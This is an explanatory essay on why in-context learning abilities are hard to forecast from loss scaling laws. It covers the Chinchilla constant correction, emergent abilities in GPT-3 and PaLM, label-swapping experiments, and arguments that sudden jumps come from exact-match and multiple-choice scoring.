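# Why in-context learning is hard to predict from scaling laws, and what that means for forecasting AI capabilities

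## In-context learning and the scaling laws

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, until it predicts a very large body of text well. They measure this with pretraining loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is in nats if the logarithm is natural. A lower loss means better prediction, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

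*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) showed that this loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training data and its computing budget grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. A fitted curve of this kind is called a scaling law. Four months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), by many of the same people, reported results for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 could often do a task after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. Improving at a task from information in the prompt, with no change to the parameters, is called in-context learning.

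A scaling law lets a developer estimate a larger model's loss before training it. It does not predict whether that model will be able to add three-digit numbers after reading five worked sums, or at what size models start to be able to. Researchers have offered five explanations for this gap: scale itself, how tests are scored, circuits that form inside the model during training, the training data, and chance. All five depend on terms that the literature uses loosely, especially "in-context learning".

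### Two meanings of in-context learning

Here is a prompt of the kind that Brown and colleagues used:

```
Translate English to French.
dog => chien
bread => pain
window => fenêtre
cheese =>
```

A model that continues the five-line prompt with "fromage" has done the translation task. Its parameters don't change, and it has only those five lines from which to infer what the user wants. This is few-shot prompting, for which Brown and colleagues typically gave 10 to 100 solved examples, as many as would fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token window. They called it one-shot with a single example and zero-shot with only an instruction, and they scored the answers on standard tests. In this sense, in-context learning is a property of a model on a particular task, so a model can have it for translation and lack it for another task.

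"Learning" may be too strong a word. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from pretraining. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, keeps their broad definition but notes that practitioners often use "in-context learning" for cases where the model appears to learn something new. With the French prompt, the model is almost certainly recognising the task, since any large collection of web text contains a lot of French.

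Kaplan and colleagues also measured the loss separately for each position in a 1,024-token context. For a model of fixed size, it falls as a power law in the position, because later tokens have more text before them and are easier to predict. Part of this decline comes from language itself, since looking further back cannot, on average, increase the uncertainty about the next token. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from this fact and assumes that the uncertainty decays as a power law. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports a similar decline for text and for successive video frames but not for images, where the loss is largest for the first pixels and near the centre. The fall in loss at later tokens measures how much information a model extracts from its context, over text in general rather than on a chosen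 task.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, condensed this into one number, the in-context learning score:

score = (loss at the 500th token) − (loss at the 50th token), averaged over many passages

Suppose a model's loss averages 2.6 nats at the 50th token and 2.2 at the 500th. Its score is 2.2 − 2.6 = −0.4. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. A more negative score means the model makes more use of context. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that these two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but they got similar results with other choices.

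The score is a difference between two losses, so it doesn't show how low either loss is. In their experiments, a model with 13 billion parameters predicted better than a tiny one at every position, but the two had nearly the same score. The large model gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, well before the 50th. A model may also be changing internally even if its score stays constant, because a further drop of 0.4 nats is probably harder to get once the loss at token 50 has improved.

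In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether few-shot accuracy and the in-context learning score rise and fall together. In 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they disabled selected attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling one kind of head sharply reduced few-shot accuracy. Disabling induction heads, which find and continue repeated patterns, had little effect on accuracy when they left the other kind intact. In models of more than 345 million parameters, however, disabling induction heads had the larger effect on the score, though the difference shrank as model size increased. They concluded that the two quantities "measure two very different things" and proposed renaming the score "token-loss difference". They also reverse the subtraction so that higher is better,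 which matters when comparing figures across papers. At least on the evidence of models this small, a forecast of the score can't be treated as a forecast of few-shot accuracy.

### The loss law

Kaplan and colleagues' simplest law has one input. With ample data, loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so that doubling the model multiplies its loss by about 0.95. The form that most later work uses comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

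L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^β is the loss added because it is trained for a finite time on a sample of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the five constants from more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters.

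The constants Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the position and colour of each point on a published graph, fitted the same formula to them, and got different constants. They traced the difference to two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. They had also averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made their fitting routine stop too early, as they later confirmed.

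The table gives each set of constants and the loss it implies for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens and for a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
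| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Loss, 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Loss, 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 2.13 | 2.11 | 2.13 |

With the corrected constants, the smaller model's loss is 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53 nats, and the larger one's is 1.817 + 0.160 + 0.153 = 2.13. Training compute is roughly 6ND operations, so the larger model uses about a hundred times the compute to reach a loss 0.40 nats lower. The geometric mean probability of the correct next token rises from about 8 percent to about 12 percent. These figures apply to Hoffmann and colleagues' text and tokenizer, and a different tokenizer would change them.

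The correction barely changes either prediction. It matters more for advice on allocating a compute budget, because the original constants imply training on about 70 tokens per parameter and the corrected ones about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues used the lower ratio, and their other two methods supported it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds that the practical guidance holds despite the dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still prints the rounded constants.

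### What an average leaves out

Neither of the formula's two inputs is a task or a prompt. Its output is an average over all tokens, most of which are irrelevant to any given ability.

Suppose that one token in 10,000 of the test text is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model reduces the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 0.5. The probability of a right answer rises from under 1 percent to about 60 percent, but the average loss falls by only 4.5/10,000, or 0.00045 nats. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between otherwise similar training runs at around 0.05 nats, about a hundred times as much, so nobody would see the improvement in the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues make the same point when they call the emergence of arithmetic "microscopic" at that scale.

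Many sudden changes in ability can also add up to a smooth decline in loss. If a thousand abilities each appeared abruptly at a different model size, and each affected a small part of the text, total loss would fall gradually. The curve would look the same if every ability improved steadily, so smooth loss is compatible with abrupt abilities but isn't evidence for them.

A change that affects a large share of tokens shows up in the loss. Olsson and colleagues saw a small bump in the loss early in training, when the in-context learning score changed. Kaplan and colleagues also found an irregularity, between one-layer and two-layer models, and left the one-layer models out of their fit.

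### Three axes on which a curve can jump

Whether an ability appears suddenly depends on the graph's horizontal axis. A researcher can plot a single model's ability against the number of tokens it has seen so far in training. She can also test finished models of different sizes once each and plot the results against parameters or compute. Or she can hold a finished model fixed and plot its ability against the number of examples in the prompt. When Brown and colleagues added examples for a task that required removing stray symbols from a word, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and it rose more steeply in larger models.

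A jump on one axis does not imply a jump on another, and the in-context learning score is the plainest case. In Olsson and colleagues' models its magnitude was under 0.15 nats until roughly 2.5 billion tokens into training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there. Plotted against the size of the finished model, the same quantity is almost flat, from two layers up to 13 billion parameters. (For the large models they had only about 15 snapshots per run, so the abruptness there is less well resolved.)

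An abrupt change during training can look like an abrupt change with model size. Suppose an ability appears suddenly in every model, after 5 billion training tokens in a large one and after 50 billion in a small one. If the developer stops all the runs at 20 billion tokens, only the large model has the ability, and a graph against model size shows a sharp jump. If she continues them all to 300 billion, both models have it and the jump disappears, even though the training curves are identical up to 20 billion tokens.

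Sparse sampling of model sizes can also produce an apparent step. The GPT-3 family has eight sizes, and the two largest have 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. An ability that improved steadily over that thirteenfold gap would look like a sudden jump between neighbouring points.

Different axes also matter to different people. A developer watching a training run cares about jumps in ability during training, while someone forecasting the next model cares about model size. Someone testing a finished model has to consider the number of examples in the prompt, because an ability that needs twenty examples will not show in a test that supplies two.

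### Fitting a curve and forecasting a model

Fitting a curve to existing results is much easier than predicting the result of a model that nobody has trained. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested the loss law above on both tasks, using Hoffmann and colleagues' own data. When they fitted the law to a full set of runs at fixed compute budgets, it described them well, including the runs that used the most compute. They then fitted it to only the low-compute runs and used it to predict the high-compute ones, the largest of which had 50 times the compute of any run used in the fit. The predictions were worse, and their accuracy fell further as the gap in compute grew. Li and Maddison's own formula, which also accounts for how many examples the model processes per update, extrapolated better in their tests, to budgets up to 1,000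 times larger, though on models of no more than 2 billion parameters.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but diverged further out, because predictions far from the data consist mostly of E, and runs on small models provide little information about E. The worked numbers support this. E accounts for 1.82 of the larger model's 2.13 nats, and the original and corrected fits differ on E by 0.12, even though they give nearly the same loss for both models.

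Scaling laws that fit the data well have misled researchers before. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of deviation from their power laws at the upper end, and the laws implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they predicted that the compute used to train Gopher, a model of 280 billion parameters, would produce a better model if it were spent on one a quarter of the size with over four times the data. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. This was a real but modest forecast, because it predicted which of two designs would be better but did not predict any test scores.

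A curve with enough free constants can perfectly fit the few-shot scores of five finished models, but it counts as a forecast of a sixth model's score only if someone fixed the curve without seeing that score. Anyone who calls an in-context learning ability predictable should therefore report which models they used to fit the curve and how many times more compute the predicted model used.

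## The view that scale brings new abilities without warning

The most direct explanation of the gap between loss and ability is that scale itself produces new abilities, with no sign of them in the results from smaller models. People who hold this view accept the scaling laws, but claim that a long series of increasingly large models can all score no better than chance on a task before the next model can do it. Most of their evidence dates from 2020 to 2023.

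### GPT-3 at eight sizes

Brown and colleagues tested all eight GPT-3 models zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size and few-shot accuracy rose faster. They took the widening gap as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning, though they warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, the smallest model averaged 40.6 points zero-shot and 50.2 few-shot, a gap of 9.6. The largest averaged 58.2 and 73.2, a gap of 15. The gap did not widen at every step, falling from 14.2 points at 2.7 billion parameters to 11.3 at 6.7 billion.

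Scores rose fairly smoothly with size on most tasks, but not on arithmetic. The table gives few-shot accuracy, in percent, on two kinds of addition and two word puzzles. In the first puzzle, the model removes stray symbols from a word. In the second, it restores a word whose letters have been rotated ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably"). Sums had to be exactly correct to count.

| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | Stray symbols | Rotated letters |
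|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.00 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 4.63 |
| 350 million | 4.10 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 9.27 |
| 760 million | 3.50 | 0.30 | 2.19 | 10.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.50 | 0.55 | 4.18 | 14.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.90 | 0.75 | 6.61 | 16.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 11.0 | 21.9 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.40 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 37.9 |

Accuracy on rotated letters improves with each larger model. Accuracy on three-digit addition stays below 1 percent for the six smallest models, then reaches 8 percent and 80 percent for the two largest. The first six addition results show a faint upward trend, with the smallest model solving 3 of the 2,000 problems and the 6.7-billion-parameter model solving 18, but someone who had only those results would have had little reason to forecast 80 percent.

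The largest model was probably not reciting sums from its training data. Brown and colleagues searched that data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test and found 17 of them. Many of the model's wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating. Examples in the prompt raised its score on three-digit addition from 34 percent with none to 66 percent with one and 80 percent with fifty. But the 13-billion-parameter model did worse on two-digit addition when given more examples, scoring 73 percent with one and 56 percent with fifty.

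### Predictable loss, unpredictable tasks

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic turned this into a general claim in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Several of them had worked on GPT-3. They argued that a large model's loss is highly predictable but its specific abilities are not, just as a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day's weather.

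They gave two examples besides GPT-3's addition. The first was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25 percent. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60 percent. The second was a family of Google models that write short computer programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 percent between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in parameters.

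Neither example is as striking as addition. The programming models improved by only seven percentage points, and Gopher's jump spans a fortyfold increase in size, from 7.1 billion to 280 billion parameters, with no Gopher models in between.

Ganguli and colleagues also described surprises that don't require a sudden jump in ability. A language model accepts any text as input, so its developer can't test everything it might do. The fantasy role-playing game AI Dungeon used GPT-3, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. An ability can therefore improve smoothly with scale and still surprise people if nobody thought to measure it.

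If harmful abilities appear abruptly, like addition, safety tests on a small model could miss what a larger one will do. CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities. Gradual improvement would leave more time to prepare defences.

### Thresholds in training compute

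The term "emergent abilities" became standard after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases from earlier work. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, performance stays close to chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above chance, so extending the earlier points could not have predicted the rise.

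As CSET points out, the one-line definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability. Taken literally, it covers an ability that develops gradually from nothing. The controversial claim, that abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably, is in the surrounding text and needs its own evidence.

Wei and colleagues plotted scores against training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Three of their tasks show how widely the thresholds vary.

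| Task | Smallest model above chance in its family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last threshold is about a hundred times the first. A model passes a threshold when it stops failing completely, which may be long before it becomes competent. The 13-billion-parameter model passes the one for three-digit addition although it gets only about one sum in twelve right. Thresholds also depend on the model family. LaMDA, a Google model, rose above chance on a similar arithmetic test only at 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 FLOPs, roughly four times the compute GPT-3 needed.

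Word in Context is the best single case for this view. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing scores 50 percent. The largest GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, and Brown and colleagues could not raise the score much by rephrasing the question. They suspected that the cause was the model's design, which reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which also reads from left to right. The version with 62 billion parameters did not have the ability, but the one with 540 billion scored above chance. More scale was enough, although the people who knew GPT-3 best had reasonably suspected its design.

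Knowing a model's loss in advance would not have been enough to predict its abilities. Wei and colleagues also plotted the MMLU scores of Gopher and Chinchilla against perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, and the curve had much the same shape as the one against compute. A developer who could predict the loss perfectly would still need to know at what loss the scores start to rise, and could learn that only from a model that had already reached that loss.

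Wei and colleagues did not claim that new abilities always require a large model. In one of their examples, learning to write out intermediate steps helped models with as few as 40 million parameters do eight-digit addition. They also considered the objection, examined in the next section, that strict scoring hides gradual progress, and replied that jumps appear on multiple-choice tests too.

### A different kind of in-context learning

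Few-shot accuracy might also rise because larger models do something different with the examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei et al., 2023) tested this on tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Brown and colleagues had left open whether a model recognises a task or learns it from the examples. Accuracy on ordinary prompts can't settle this, because a model could get the labels "positive" and "negative" right either way.

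Jerry Wei and colleagues separated the two by changing the labels. In one experiment, they swapped the labels in the examples, so that every positive review was marked negative and every negative one positive. They still scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed its prompt would score below 50 percent accuracy. In another, they replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", which a model can use correctly only by learning from the examples. Most prompts had 16 examples of each label.

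When Jerry Wei and colleagues fully swapped the labels, the average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent. PaLM's accuracy fell to as low as 31 percent. The accuracy of the four GPT-3 models they tested, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, fell no further than chance. The researchers concluded that only large models can override what they learned in pretraining.

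Even small models could learn unrelated labels when the task was easy. The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of four InstructGPT models on film reviews from two collections, SST-2 and RT, labelled "foo" and "bar". OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, but Jerry Wei and colleagues assumed that they increase from left to right.

| Examples from | Questions from | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 |
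|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 80 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| SST-2 | RT | 54 | 63 | 90 | 93 |
| RT | SST-2 | 44 | 61 | 90 | 92 |

When the examples and questions came from the same collection, the smallest model scored 80 percent. When they came from different collections, its score fell to around chance, while the scores of the two largest models barely changed. The smaller models may have learned something narrower than "foo means bad". Each score comes from only 100 questions, so its standard error is up to 5 points, but the two smallest models' scores fell by much more than that.

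On harder tasks, the smaller models failed altogether. One test, RTE, asks whether one sentence follows from another. With unrelated labels, PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion. On a hate-speech test, PaLM's performance jumped earlier, between 8 and 62 billion.

The mid-sized models are perhaps the most informative. On film reviews, text-curie-001 scored 74 points lower with swapped labels than with unrelated ones. It could learn a new label from the prompt but kept using the usual meaning of a familiar one.

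If this is right, a small model's few-shot score mostly measures how well it recognises a task, while a large model's score also measures how well it learns from the examples. A forecaster who extends the small models' curve would therefore miss the improvement that comes from learning from the examples.

The link to scale is weaker than the headline result suggests. Jerry Wei and colleagues classed every GPT-3 model as "small", including the one with 175 billion parameters, because none of them followed swapped labels. This is circular, because it defines size by the behaviour that size is supposed to explain. The size of text-davinci-002 is not public, so for swapped labels the clean evidence on size comes from three PaLM models. Google also trained versions of those three models on tasks phrased as instructions, and none of these versions fell below chance, so further training had removed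 the ability without changing the models' size.

Jerry Wei and colleagues found similar evidence in another experiment. They gave models lists of numbers in two classes, divided by a hidden linear rule, and asked which class a new list belonged to. With 16 numbers per list, the largest of OpenAI's Codex models, which are made for writing code, beat random guessing by 19 percentage points, while the smaller ones beat it by no more than 9. The PaLM models, tested with up to 8 numbers per list, performed about equally well at all three sizes. Wei and colleagues accept that size alone may not produce this ability.

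Large models seem to learn from the examples, but pretraining still influences their answers. If text-davinci-002 had reversed every answer, its accuracy would have fallen to 9.7 percent, but it fell only to 22.5 percent. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) later reported that models usually do significantly worse with swapped labels than with ordinary ones.

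### The argument and its weakest step

Put together, these results support an argument with four premises:

1. Pretraining loss falls smoothly with scale, and scaling laws predict it.
2. On some tasks, few-shot scores stay near chance over a range of model sizes and are well above chance in a larger model.
3. The increase in scale caused the change.
4. Nothing that researchers could have measured on the smaller models would have shown that it was coming.

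Therefore, a developer who knows a planned model's loss and every smaller model's scores still can't tell which new tasks the planned model will be able to do.

Researchers don't dispute the scores. Whether better measurements would have given a warning depends largely on how researchers score the answers. The claim that scale caused the change has the weakest support in these papers.

One problem with the evidence for this view is that it covers few model sizes, which can make a steady rise look like a sudden jump. GPT-3's decisive gain in three-digit addition falls between two neighbouring sizes, as does Gopher's gain on MMLU, and PaLM has only three sizes.

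These papers also report only one training run for each model size. Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, but retraining the model once cost too much, so they could hardly have trained it several times to check whether three-digit addition appeared each time. If abilities vary by chance between otherwise identical runs, one series of models can show a jump at a size where another series would not.

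Comparisons between model families are worse, because the models differ in more than size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion were near chance. PaLM did better than chance on all 14 with only 62 billion parameters and less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training data may have been better, with more code and more languages, or that splitting numbers into separate digits may have helped. Nobody had tested these explanations one at a time, because doing so would have cost too much.

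PaLM's result on Word in Context avoids this problem because its models share the same training data and procedure, but the evidence is a jump in performance between two models.

### Thresholds that moved

None of the three tasks in the table of thresholds would seriously test a leading model in 2026, so the 2022 thresholds are now mostly of historical interest. Some were already falling when Wei and colleagues published their list. One group had found that training on instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only at around 68 billion. Another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained using human feedback, to those of much larger models. Chinchilla beat chance on MMLU with 70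 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's size, and used about the same amount of compute as Gopher.

Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed, and that better data or training could lower it. Their figures show what particular models needed at the time, so they do not support a rule that a given ability requires 10^23 FLOPs.

The model size at which an ability appears can shift with data, architecture and later training. This weakens the claim that scale is the cause, but it makes forecasting harder, because forecasters have to account for these factors as well as compute. Their results so far are mixed. CSET describes forecasting competitions in which participants in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests by 2022, but made much more accurate forecasts the following year for 2023.

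## The view that sudden jumps come from the scoring

If the correct answer to a sum is 1,103, exact-match scoring gives 1,102 a zero, the same score as an unrelated word. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this kind of scoring is the main cause of the jumps that other researchers had attributed to scale. In their view, larger models get steadily better at each token of an answer, but a score that ignores partial progress hides this until the answer is nearly perfect. They claim that the same outputs, scored differently, show smooth and predictable improvement.

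### From single tokens to whole answers

Take an answer of L tokens, and suppose that the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p × p × … × p, or p^L. The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a ten-token answer:

| p | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
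| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors but brings accuracy to only 11 percent. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 removes fewer errors but adds 79 percentage points. Someone who looks only at the last column would see accuracy stay low for a long time and then rise quickly.

The loss falls as a power of model size. Since p is e^−loss, accuracy on a whole answer of L tokens is about exp(−L × loss). Schaeffer and colleagues used these relationships as their mathematical model, which treats every token as equally hard. They acknowledge that this is false.

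A test with few questions makes the flat part of the curve look even flatter. With p = 0.40, a model gets a ten-token answer right about once in 10,000 attempts. On a test of 2,000 questions it will most likely score zero, just like a model with p = 0.10.

### Rescoring old results and making new jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues first examined arithmetic by GPT-3 and InstructGPT. They kept the models' answers but scored them by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. The jump became a smooth improvement. When they went back to accuracy but used many more test questions, small models that had appeared to fail completely beat chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts, while edit distance changed almost in proportion to length.

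They then surveyed the abilities on BIG-Bench that an existing list described as looking emergent. More than 92 percent of these appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If abilities really appeared suddenly, the jumps should show up under many kinds of score. But the percentage means little without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores anyway. The better evidence is that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities for all the options.

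Finally, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" produced jumps on purpose in vision models. LeNet, a small image-recognition network, classifies handwritten digits more accurately as it grows, with no sudden change. The paper redefined success as classifying all K images in a set correctly. The chance of this is p^L, with images in place of tokens. Under this rule, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly, and the new curve resembled a published one from BIG-Bench. A scoring rule can therefore create a jump, but this experiment doesn't show that scoring created any particular jump in a language model.

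### Ranks and greedy decoding

In the derivation, p is the probability that the model gives to the right token. This fits tests that sample each token from the model's probabilities. Many tests instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. If the right token has a probability of 0.28, greedy decoding succeeds when every other token has a lower probability and fails when one of them has 0.30. The loss is the same in both cases, so a scaling law for loss can't predict which will happen.

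Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured ranks to fill this gap. They define RBP_k as the share of tokens in a text for which the right token is among the model's k most probable ones. RBP_1 is then the share of tokens that greedy decoding would get right. In 24 models from four families, they found that

−log RBP_k ∝ S^−α

where S is the number of parameters, leaving out those that turn tokens into vectors. The law generally fits about as well as the one for loss. For k = 1 the exponents are also close: for the Pythia models on Wikipedia text, α is 0.079 for rank and 0.087 for loss. The pattern breaks down when k approaches the size of the vocabulary, perhaps because nearly every right token is then included and noise dominates.

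Yue and colleagues use the law to explain sudden jumps. If a task requires N correct tokens in a row, and the tokens are independent, the success rate is (RBP_1)^N, or exp(−C × N × S^−α) for some constant C. This curve is S-shaped, near zero for small models and near one for very large ones.

They add that longer answers make the rise sharper, but their formula doesn't support this when model size is plotted on the usual logarithmic scale. Multiplying the answer length N by a constant has the same effect as dividing the model size S by another constant, so a longer answer shifts the curve towards larger models without changing its shape. Only α affects the steepness. Going from 10 to 90 percent success requires reducing the exponent's absolute value by a factor of about 22, so the model must grow by a factor of 22^(1/α), which is about 17 orders of magnitude for α = 0.079.

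GPT-3's improvement at addition was far steeper. In Brown and colleagues' tests, accuracy on three-digit sums rose from 0.15 to 0.90 percent between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, which under this formula implies an α of about 0.08, whatever the length of the answer. Between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, it rose from 0.90 to 80.4 percent, which implies an α of about 0.94. The first α is imprecise because the smallest model got only three sums right, but it isn't off by a factor of ten.

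A cruder calculation supports the same conclusion. If each sum has three independent digits, the implied accuracy per digit is 11 percent for the smallest model, 21 percent at 6.7 billion parameters, 44 percent at 13 billion and 93 percent at 175 billion. Digits aren't really independent, since one missed carry can make several of them wrong. Still, correcting for strict scoring reveals some progress among the small models, and most of the jump remains. The improvement on these tokens may have been gradual, but it must have become much faster after 6.7 billion parameters, and an exponent fitted to general text would not have predicted that.

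### Why multiple-choice accuracy stays hard to predict

A multiple-choice question requires only one choice, so p^L doesn't explain jumps on such tests. Wei and colleagues had used this as an argument against the scoring view. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of these jumps in how testers calculate the score. They used twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and models from five families, with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated how closely a family's scores tracked training compute.

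The tester starts from the log-probability the model gives to the right option and transforms it in several steps. The table shows these steps for ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. The last column gives the share of questions on which the score's correlation with compute was above 0.75.

| Quantity | How the tester gets it | Questions that track compute closely |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right option | From the model | About 90% |
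| Probability of the right option | Exponentiate | About 90% |
| Right option's share | Divide by the total probability of all the options | About 40% |
| Brier score | Add the squared errors over the options | About 40% |
| Accuracy | 1 if the right option has the largest share, otherwise 0 | Lower still |

Most of the predictability is lost when the right option's probability is divided by the total for all the options, because this step is the first to include the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, with the rest going to tokens that aren't options. The right option has half of the total, and the model scores a point. A larger model gives the right option 0.04 but gives one wrong option 0.05. The right option's share falls to 40 percent and the model loses the point, even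 though it has improved on the measure that scaling laws predict.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects don't cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them has enough to beat the right option, so the gains and losses aren't symmetrical. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. They leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

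The later paper amends the 2023 paper and shares all three of its authors. The 2023 paper treated smoothness and predictability as the same thing, arguing that a continuous metric would give smooth, predictable changes. The Brier score is continuous, and it tracked compute better than accuracy did. But it could not restore the correlation lost at the division, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. For forecasting, the probabilities a score depends on matter as much as whether it gives partial credit.

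### Whole answers and scores chosen afterwards

Some critics accept the rescored curves but don't think they show much. Jason Wei, lead author on *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, has argued that only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic, Quanta Magazine reported. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to a user. Wei also restates the scoring argument in its strongest form in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* and finds that it doesn't convincingly debunk emergence.

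A defender of the scoring view can reply that the smooth score can be used to forecast the strict one, by extrapolating p and then calculating p^L. This works for short answers, but the longer the answer, the more a small error in p distorts the forecast. If the next model's p is forecast to be between 0.93 and 0.97, its forecast accuracy on ten-token answers is between 48 and 74 percent. On hundred-token answers it is between 0.07 and 4.8 percent, a nearly seventyfold range.

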